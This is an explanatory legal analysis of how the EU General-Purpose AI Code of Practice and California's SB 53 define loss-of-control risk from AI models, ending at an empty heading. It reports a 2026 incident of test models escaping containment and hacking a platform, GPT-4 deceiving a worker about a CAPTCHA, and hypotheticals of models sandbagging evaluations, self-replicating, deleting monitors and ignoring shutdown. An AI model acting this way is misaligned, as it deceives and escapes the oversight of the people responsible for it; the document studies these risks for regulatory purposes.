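# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53 define loss-of-control risk

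## What are the EU Code and SB 53, and which developers do they reach?

In the ordinary sense, people control an AI model as long as they can tell it what to do, change how it behaves and switch it off. They lose control if they lose any one of these abilities. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing in an offline environment broke out of it, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

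Two legal texts attach duties to loss-of-control risk, and both aim at the few companies that build the most powerful models. The first is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code" from here on), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The second is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 is itself law, while the Code is a voluntary way to comply with an EU law that binds these companies whether or not they sign.

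### The Code's place under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to document it and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties in Article 55(1): evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model physically and digitally secure.

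A model is presumed to fall into this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold as part of the class.

Article 55 gives little detail on what the duties involve in practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates codes of practice to fill in that detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted this Code over nine months, with several rounds of comment from providers, civil society and other specialists. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the Commission confirmed it as an official compliance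 tool on 1 August 2025. Lawyers call this arrangement co-regulation, in which the legislature sets the binding duty, people outside government work out with industry how to meet it, and a public authority endorses the result.

In its *General FAQ* on the Code, the European Commission promises signatories that enforcement will concentrate on whether they adhere to the Code. The Commission also expects them to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers. However, the Code's statement of objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In July 2026 the Commission said the same about a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports. CSET overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a "presumption of conformity", which the Act reserves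 for harmonised European standards. The Code serves only until those standards exist.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 providers that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. The list has changed since the launch, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 names. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

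Providers without a model with systemic risk may sign the chapter voluntarily, so a company's name on the list does not prove that it has such a model. The Commission expects these voluntary signatories to specify which of their models they will apply the chapter to.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the Commission's list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55. It has to show compliance by other adequate means, report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works. It also forgoes the legal certainty that signing offers, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter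 on safety and security* (2025) noted. The Code in effect serves as a standard even for companies that rejected it, because the easiest way to defend different measures is to compare them with the Code's.

The number of companies affected is less settled than the 10^25 figure suggests. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces alongside the Code's text, they explained that the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which by definition few developers have. But the compute threshold stays fixed as the most advanced models improve, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission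 to raise the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, consider criteria other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

The Commission seems to be looking beyond those 5 to 15 companies. In late August 2026, weeks after its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect, it sent out requests for information about safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that the Commission has not named the companies and that a request is not a finding of a breach. A request also does not show that the recipient has a model with systemic risk, so the figure of 30 is not a count of covered providers.

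### How California arrived at SB 53

SB 53 is California's second attempt to regulate developers of large AI models. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which would have required these developers to adopt safety protocols before training, build in the ability to shut a model down completely, undergo annual independent audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he called in his veto statement for regulation based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He convened a group of experts to provide that analysis.

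The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the problem behind the motto as an evidence dilemma, in which regulating too early may entrench the wrong practices but waiting too long leaves the public exposed. The proposed solution was to let companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, design their own risk management. They would have to disclose the evidence for it, and government would be able to check their claims.

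Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations in July 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), later amendments addressing opponents' concerns removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

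SB 53 creates two classes of company, frontier developers and large frontier developers. AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

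Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents, the statute's term for a short list of grave events. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers only. Chief among them is the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks. (The statute's name for it is "frontier AI framework"; the Code's equivalent is the "Safety and Security Framework", of which signatories notify the AI Office.)

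SB 53 is a statute, so it applies without anyone having to sign it. The Assembly committee stressed that it prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose, but a company must follow whatever standards it has written down, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. The Code is voluntary but far more detailed. Signatories must, with some exceptions, bring in independent external evaluators, and the Code sets out 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. On external evaluation, SB 53 requires disclosure. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it approaches the use of third parties, and the report it publishes with each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

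Newsom has since moved back towards parts of the bill he vetoed. On 18 November 2026 his office announced recommendations for state-set standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators could not introduce bills to enact these proposals until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Two laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require any developer to be audited.

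### Where the thresholds fall

California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Exceeding the EU threshold creates a presumption that a model belongs to the AI Act's systemic-risk class, which the provider can contest, while California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. The systemic-risk class has no revenue test. The examples below apply these rules to four hypothetical developers, each with a model on the EU market.

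| Operations used in training | Group revenue in the preceding year | Under the AI Act | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | $2 billion | No presumption of systemic risk, though the Commission may designate the model | Outside the law |
| 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Outside the law |
| 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer |
| 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer |

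Legislators use training compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model could be because developers can estimate it before training starts. The Code's chairs worried that the 10^25 threshold would cover models well behind the frontier, while Singer and Phillips-Robins worried that SB 53's 10^26 threshold would miss models that could be dangerous. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, although other major laboratories seemed likely to cross it soon. DeepSeek's models fell below it, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. More efficient training methods could make compute a less reliable proxy, since they let developers reach the same abilities with less of it.

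Both regimes provide for revision. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can choose whether to sign a new version. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies to cover as one of the open design questions.

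### Capability, propensity and internal use

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. For example, a model that can find and exploit a flaw in a company's network has a cyber capability, but whether it does so without being told to depends on its propensity. The distinction matters for loss of control because a capable model may never resist its operators, while a model inclined to resist them may not be capable enough to succeed. The Code treats both as possible sources of systemic risk. The capabilities it lists include evading human oversight and self-replication, and the propensities include misalignment with human intent and "power-seeking". SB 53 has no separate term for propensity, and the thresholds it requires in a safety framework concern capabilities.

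Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before release or without any release. A company might use an unreleased model to write code or run experiments for months without the public knowing. The Code and SB 53 both cover internal use. Under the Code, a signatory's framework must take account of the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells, and the glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk (its term for a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage) from internal use, and to send summaries of their assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The statute does not define "internal use", so it is arguable whether a model that is only being tested, as OpenAI's were in July 2026, counts as being in use.

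## What does the EU Code mean by loss of control?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as risks from humans losing the ability "to reliably direct ...". The two-sentence definition, in Appendix 1.4, also names eight possible sources of these risks, such as deception and self-replication. Loss of control is one of four "specified systemic risks" in the appendix, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

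### Three abilities, and whose they are

The three verbs match the ordinary sense of control, and the "or" between them means that losing any one ability counts as loss of control. Directing concerns what a model does while it runs, whereas modifying means changing the model itself, for instance by retraining it. A model might follow every instruction but behave during retraining in a way that leaves its old goals intact. People could direct that model and shut it down, but not modify it. A model that has copied itself to outside servers may be impossible to shut down even if every copy is doing useful work.

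The word "reliably" applies to all three verbs, so control that fails now and then may already count as lost. Without that word, a developer could claim to be in control as long as the off switch worked some of the time. However, the Code gives no failure rate. If a model obeys a shutdown command in 98 of 100 tests, whether that is reliable depends on what the model does in the other two, and two signatories could both read the text correctly and reach different answers.

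The drafters can hardly have meant to exclude a model that nobody could ever steer, even though "losing" control, read literally, implies that people had it to begin with. Recital (i) of the chapter, one of its introductory principles, calls for reading the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The definition refers to "humans" rather than to the provider or the user. This has several consequences:

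- A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can no longer change or switch off the copies that others download. But the people who run those copies can, so publishing the weights is not in itself a loss of control.
- If thieves steal a model and it does what they tell it to, humans are still directing it. The Code deals with theft mainly through its security commitment.
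- If a user cannot stop an AI agent but the provider can, some human still has control.

Under this reading, even a model that secretly obeyed one rogue employee would count as controlled, which is a strange result. A purposive reading could avoid it by requiring that the people responsible for the model still control it. The Code does not specify which humans matter. The same gap affects "human intent" in the list of origins, because users and providers often want different things from a model.

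The glossary gives "model", the last word of the definition, a broad meaning. In risk assessment, it generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. A signatory therefore cannot assess only the version it sells.

### Eight possible origins

Appendix 1.3 of the Code has a longer list of potential sources of systemic risk. It sorts them into three groups, which are capabilities, propensities, and affordances together with other contextual factors. Affordances are what a model's set-up allows it to do, for example through the tools it can use. Each of the eight origins of loss of control corresponds to a listed capability or propensity.

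| Origin | What it means | Type of source in Appendix 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | The model pursues something other than what people meant, or disregards things they value, such as fundamental rights | Propensity |
| Self-reasoning | The model can reason about itself and its situation, including whether someone is testing it | Capability |
| Self-replication | The model can copy itself, so switching off one copy may leave others running | Capability |
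| Self-improvement | The model can make itself more capable, so safeguards tested on an earlier version may stop working | Capability |
| Deception | The model's behaviour systematically gives others false beliefs | Both |
| Resistance to goal modification | The model obstructs attempts to change what it is pursuing | Propensity |
| Power-seeking behaviour | The model acquires resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs | Propensity |
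| Autonomously creating or improving AI | The model builds or upgrades other AI models or systems without people directing the work | Capability |

The Code presents this list as causes of loss of control. For the other three specified risks, the second sentence begins "This includes" and gives examples of the risk itself, but for loss of control it begins "Such risks may emerge from". The glossary likewise defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to the risk, alone or with others. A model that deceives its testers is therefore a reason to worry about losing control, but does not prove that anyone has lost control.

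In practice the same items also serve as warning signs, because evaluators need to measure the risk before humans lose control of a model. They can test whether it copies itself or hides what it is doing. Resistance to goal modification is harder to classify. A failed attempt to resist is only a warning, but if the model succeeds, people have already lost the ability to modify it, so the cause and the loss are the same event.

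The table also shows why neither capability tests nor behavioural tests are enough alone. Four of the eight origins are things a model can do, three are things it tends to do, and Appendix 1.3 lists deception as both. None is an affordance, although several affordances in Appendix 1.3 directly affect control, including access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems. For example, a model with passwords to a company's cloud account is harder to shut down than the same model on an isolated computer.

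Loss of control could also have origins other than these eight. Appendix 1.3 includes the capabilities to operate autonomously and to evade human oversight, and a tendency to "collude" with other AI models, but the definition of loss of control does not name any of these. The appendix describes its list as non-exhaustive. If humans lost control of a model for some other reason, such as a badly designed shutdown procedure, the first sentence of the definition would still apply.

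Deception is the only one of the eight that the glossary defines. It covers behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including evading oversight, and the Code's example is a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, so evaluators don't have to settle whether a model can have intentions, but this also makes the term very broad. A model that repeats the same factual error to everyone who asks also systematically produces false beliefs, even though Appendix 1.3 lists misinformation and "hallucination" as a separate tendency. The part about evading oversight matters most for loss of control, because people who rely on misleading test results may not notice that their control is failing.

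A smaller mismatch is that Appendix 1.3 refers to "harmful resistance to goal modification", while the definition of loss of control omits "harmful". Developers want their models to resist some changes, for example when a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. The definition would treat that resistance as a possible origin of loss of control unless read together with Appendix 1.3.

### A risk without a minimum level of harm

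The definitions of the other specified risks all give some indication of scale. Cyber offence concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", harmful manipulation concerns large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the CBRN definition includes "significantly" lowering the barriers to such weapons. The definition of loss of control gives no indication of scale, whether in deaths, money or number of people affected. The phrase "risks from" implies that some harm follows from the loss of control, but any amount of harm would fit the definition.

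The missing threshold matters because signatories cannot decide that loss of control is irrelevant to their model and leave it out. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, they identify most systemic risks by compiling a list of candidates and analysing their nature and sources. Point (2) of the measure automatically adds four specified risks, including loss of control. CSET notes that providers must always assess these four. That duty is stricter than the description by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, which says the four risks require particular attention.

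The Code addresses severity through its rules on interpretation. Recital (i) directs signatories, "in instances of doubt", to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith in light of two definitions in the AI Act. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as requiring a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale.

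Two hypothetical cases show the difference this makes. In the first, a customer-service chatbot built on a powerful model keeps ignoring requests to end conversations. People cannot reliably direct it, so the case fits the wording of Appendix 1.4, but the harm is slight and the operator can disconnect it. In the second, a model keeps copies of itself running on servers in several countries and uses them to attack banks. Both cases fit the wording, but only the second looks like a systemic risk under the AI Act. The signatory whose model powers the chatbot would still have to assess that model for loss of control, but it could concentrate on scenarios in which serious harm might spread.

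How far recital (i) limits the definition is debatable. The AI Office could argue that the wording is clear, so there is no doubt to resolve and minor losses of control should be assessed too. A signatory could reply that a definition with no level of harm always leaves doubt. The disagreement would affect the result of the assessment more than the decision to assess the risk, because signatories must later estimate the risk's probability and severity and decide whether it is acceptable.

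### How the wording developed

The starting point was *Recital 110*, a passage in the AI Act's preamble. In it, the EU legislature noted that international approaches had identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and separately mentioned models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital did not use the phrase "loss of control" or explain what control consists of.

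The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described loss of control in a single line, as issues related to the inability to control "powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". It treated the use of models to automate AI research as a separate risk, on the grounds that this could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. The draft listed six risks, all of which signatories would have had to treat as systemic. Its expert drafters also asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk belonged on the list.

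The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and folded automated AI research into it. It described an inability to "oversee and control" powerful autonomous AI that might threaten public safety or cause other systemic risks. Its examples were evading human oversight and a tendency to "deceive" (the quotation marks are in the draft). A note on the changes explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, although signatories should consider them when analysing risks. The final text makes the same distinction by presenting the eight items as origins.

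The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the signatories' task as "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need further assessment and mitigation. The final Code replaced this with a commitment to identify systemic risks, and under Measure 2.1 signatories have no choice about the four specified risks.

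Between the second draft and the final text of July 2025, the definition changed in five ways that affect its meaning:

- The name went back to "loss of control", and the drafters removed the reference to overseeing a model. People who cannot see what a model is doing but can still reliably direct, change and stop it have not lost control under the final wording. Weak oversight is now a source of risk instead.
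- The three verbs and the word "reliably" replaced a general inability to control.
- The words "powerful autonomous" disappeared, so the definition no longer depends on how independently a model operates.
- The clause about threats to public safety also disappeared. It was never a precise threshold, but it did tie the risk to a kind of harm.
- The list of origins grew to include self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Most of these had appeared elsewhere in the drafts since November 2024, as capabilities or propensities.

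It is unclear who pressed for these changes. The drafters received 354 responses to their survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, and they said this feedback led to substantial changes. But in the second draft's note on the risk list, they don't attribute any change to a particular company, government or campaign group. Much of the final wording can be traced to recital 110 and the early lists of sources, so the definition may result as much from combining existing text as from lobbying.

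The AI Office raised a different concern, about whether the list belonged in the Code. In a comment printed in the second draft, it pointed out that all providers, including those that do not sign, must interpret "systemic risk" in the same way. It suggested that parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so Appendix 1.4 does not bind companies that have refused to sign, such as Meta. However, recital 110 would make it hard for Meta to argue that control is not among the systemic risks it must assess. The Commission's press release on the finished Code also gave loss of control over a model as an example of systemic risk, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

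### Does loss of control belong on the list?

A provider could object that the risk is too speculative for a mandatory list. Analysts can extrapolate from the long history of cyberattacks and chemical attacks, but there is no comparable record of people permanently losing control of an AI model, so any estimate of the probability and severity would rest largely on judgement. A provider could also object that the risk is hard to measure. Evaluators can test a capability by setting a task, but a propensity may appear only in particular circumstances. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it, so a reassuring result may not mean that the model is safe.

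In the second draft, the drafters set out general criteria for listing risks. Some concern the nature of the harm, such as whether it could develop faster than people can respond or be impossible to reverse. Others are practical. Major international frameworks should recognise the risk, and the drafters' reference points included the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. Methods for assessing the risk should exist or be ones that developers "can reasonably" create, and earlier work should have shown that at least some aspects can be assessed.

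These criteria answer the objection that the risk is speculative fairly well. A risk can be serious enough to study before it has caused a disaster, and Samwald and colleagues add a precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. Signatories should consider current trends in research and adoption when identifying such risks. The objection has also become weaker since the Code was drafted, because in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and acted outside limits that their developer had set, whether or not the episode meets the Code's definition.

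The criteria are less convincing on measurement, because they allow methods that do not exist yet and require evidence on only some aspects of a risk. The final Code nevertheless calls on signatories to define measurable risk tiers for loss of control now. Such tiers are easier to define for self-replication, where an evaluator can check whether a model copied itself, than for misalignment with human values, where people may disagree about the right answer.

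Civil-society groups also criticised the list of risks that every signatory must assess. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, objected that the third draft had left fundamental-rights risks off this list. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) argued that the omission departed from the international consensus, since the International Scientific Report also recognises such risks. Neither objection concerned loss of control, but both raise the question of why it stayed on the list when discrimination did not, even though Recital 110 mentions both and the second draft had listed both under the same criteria.

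One possible explanation is that the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate, whereas automating AI research takes a very capable model. That argument is weaker for the discrimination described in the second draft, which was on a scale that only a widely used general-purpose model could cause. Under the final Code, signatories must consider discrimination and privacy when they list possible risks, but they assess these risks further only if they identify them as systemic.

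## What does SB 53 mean by a model evading control?

SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" in its findings and in its list of reportable incidents, but never defines it. The closest it comes is the evasion clause in its definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This clause applies only together with a high threshold for deaths, injuries or damage, whereas the Code's definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm.

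### A chain of conditions

Under section 22757.11(c), in AGORA's copy of the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity would "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm is severe enough: over 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
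5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident, a frontier model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Evasion without the prospect of such harm is therefore not a catastrophic risk. Suppose a weak model copies itself to a rented server and spends a week solving maths problems, ignoring commands to stop. The model has evaded control, but nobody could foresee 51 casualties. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law obscures this point by listing evasion and the harm threshold as separate items, as if either were enough.

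However, the harm only has to be foreseeable. If the model on the rented server were also good at attacking power grids, the same uneventful week would be strong evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the developer would know it could not stop a dangerous model.

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. This leaves more room for argument about evasion than about weapons. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that experts disagreed considerably about the risk from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because there was still little evidence. A sceptical developer could have argued in 2025 that catastrophic evasion was not foreseeable. That argument has been harder to make since OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Three industry groups, including the California Chamber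 of Commerce, complained that the whistleblower provisions, which depend on the same definition, were "inherently subjective" and needed a clearer threshold.

It is also unclear whether lost business counts toward the property threshold. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data or stolen cryptocurrency could count. But if an escaped model forced several airports to close, airlines might lose more than $1 billion in revenue without anyone losing property in the usual sense. An earlier version of the bill counted damage to "rights in money or property", which may have covered more of these losses.

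### Does "evading" require intent?

People usually say that someone evades control when that person escapes it through effort or cunning, as a suspect evades the police. SB 53 does not specify whether a model has to do anything comparable. There are at least three ways to read the word:

- The model must aim to escape. A model that hides a copy of itself because engineers plan to retrain it would meet this test.
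- The model's behaviour must defeat attempts to control it, whatever its aim. A coding agent that deletes a monitoring program because the program slows its work would meet this test too.
- Operators must be unable to stop the model, whatever the reason. This would include a model that keeps running only because the off switch is broken.

The drafting history somewhat supports a narrow reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, describes a duty on developers to publish a protocol for how they test for risks from malfunctions, misuse and models evading control. The separate mention of malfunctions suggests that evasion meant more than a technical fault. The September analysis makes a similar distinction. It first describes a boat-racing program that collected points by driving in circles instead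 of finishing the race. "Beyond malfunctions", it then says, some models have shown rudimentary abilities to evade oversight. In one of its examples, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a test meant to keep bots off a website, and claimed to have impaired vision.

Other parts of the law support a broader reading. The Legislature's findings attribute catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control among the examples. The evasion clause is the only part of the definition that deals specifically with control, so if it excluded malfunctions, it would leave out some of what the findings describe. Section 5 of the act also calls for a liberal interpretation that serves the act's purposes.

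The second reading fits the text best. The definition requires a frontier model "doing" one of the three listed things, so it is hard to apply to a case where a switch fails and the model does nothing. But the clause doesn't mention intent, purpose or knowledge, although California's drafters had used such terms before. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, limited one of its categories to crimes involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A test based on behaviour also avoids asking a court to establish a model's intent.

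A developer should still be cautious about dismissing the case where the off switch is broken, because a lawyer could argue that a model evades control if it keeps working after operators try to stop it. The developer would also gain little by leaving this case out of its risk assessment, since the physical danger is the same whether or not the evasion clause applies.

### Is escaping either the developer or the user enough?

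Read literally, "developer or user" means that evading either one's control is enough. If a hospital's AI agent ignores the hospital's command to stop, it has evaded its user's control, even if the developer can still cut off its access. Under the Code's definition, which refers only to "humans", that agent may still be under control. A developer could argue that SB 53 requires a model to evade both, but that reading would exclude cases in which people die before the developer notices a problem.

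SB 53 does not define "user". The word could mean everyone who types a question into a chatbot or only the businesses that run the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, paraphrases the clause as evading the control of "developers or deployers". That suggests "user" means the businesses, although a court might give more weight to the word's ordinary meaning.

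It is also unclear how the clause applies when the developer and the user want different things. Suppose a user persuades a model to ignore the developer's safety rules and help with an attack. The model has arguably escaped the developer's control, because it is doing something the developer has forbidden. But if this counted as evasion, most misuse would fall under the clause, and the limits in the other two parts of the definition, such as the requirement of "expert-level" help with weapons, would have little effect. The better reading is that the user, rather than the model, has evaded the developer's controls.

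A model that refuses a user's order to poison a reservoir has literally evaded the user's control. But the refusal prevents harm, so it does not meet the harm threshold in SB 53's definition.

The reference to the developer also covers a model that secretly obeys a rogue employee, a case the Code handles badly. Such a model has evaded the control of its frontier developer. The reference is less useful for models with published weights. Developers do not control downloaded copies, as the Assembly committee's July analysis noted, so a downloaded copy can evade only the control of the person running it.

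### Harm that builds up over many events

The phrase "single incident" probably applies to deaths and injuries as well as property damage, even though it comes right after the words on property damage. The Assembly committee's September analysis applied it to all three, and the Legislature had no obvious reason to treat them differently.

The meaning of "incident" matters more. If a model escapes once and then steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over 18 months, the total loss is $1.2 billion. This meets the threshold if the escape is the incident, because all the losses arise from it, but no incident comes close if each theft is a separate one.

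The wording of the evasion clause favours counting the escape as the incident. The definition refers to an incident involving a model evading control, and it sets no deadline by which the harm must follow. A developer could reply that lawmakers considered broader wording and dropped it. The July version covered harm from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct", which would clearly have included the 600,000 thefts. The enacted law covers only harm from a single incident.

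Harm from many small failures is harder to fit under the definition. Suppose 60 hospitals each run their own copy of a model, and over a year each copy ignores one command to stop, with one death each time. The deaths total more than 50, but they come from 60 separate incidents, unless a common cause such as a faulty update makes them one. The definition also fits poorly with a gradual loss of control, in which companies hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. There might be no particular day or event when a model evaded control.

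### Overlap with crimes and cyberattacks

The second part of the definition covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. A model that escapes its developer and then attacks banks would satisfy both this part and the evasion clause. Either is enough for a catastrophic risk, so the developer doesn't need to decide which one applies.

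A model can meet the second part of the definition while following instructions. If a criminal tells an AI agent to attack a hospital network and then leaves it alone for a week, the second part applies because nobody is supervising the agent, but the agent isn't evading control because it is doing what its user asked. If the criminal instead directs the attack step by step, the second part probably doesn't apply either, because a human is supervising. The July version would have covered a model that only assisted in a cyberattack. The enacted definition leaves out attacks that a human supervises, however much damage they do, unless the model also evades someone's control or helps with a listed weapon.

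The evasion clause covers some harm that the list of crimes omits. A model that manages a power grid might not return control when told to, because it calculates that its own plan is better. If the plan fails and 60 people die in the blackout, a human who had done the same might be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder, and manslaughter is not on the list. The list also omits vandalism and arson. In these cases, the evasion clause may be the only way the risk counts as catastrophic.

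Supervision may also be present but ineffective. For example, an engineer might watch an agent throughout an attack and repeatedly press the stop button without effect. Such oversight is arguably not "meaningful", in which case the second part applies. The evasion clause covers the case either way, because the agent has clearly escaped the engineer's control.

### What the exclusions remove

Three exclusions follow the main definition. The first covers risks from information in a model's output if that information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It reflects advice from the Governor's working group, quoted by the Assembly committee, to concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. This exclusion matters mainly for weapons, and it probably wouldn't apply to a model that escapes by using a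 well-known software flaw, because the danger there comes from the model's actions rather than the information it provides.

The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency lawfully uses a model in a military operation, the resulting deaths do not make the model a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the model evades the agency's control during the operation, because the operation is lawful federal activity but the government did not choose the evasion. Under a separate provision, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer, so the contract might settle the question first.

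The third exclusion covers harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". AI agents nearly always work through other software, such as web browsers and payment systems, but that alone does not exclude the harm they cause. The exclusion probably applies if an agent sends a routine order to a trading program and the program crashes because of its own bug. It does not apply if the agent has escaped and is using the program to move stolen money, because the agent has then contributed materially. The exclusion adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution, but it makes clear that a model's presence in a system does not by itself meet that requirement.

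Under another section of the law, a loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage. If news of an escaped model cut its developer's market value by $5 billion but caused no other damage, the risk would not meet the threshold.

### Where the clause came from

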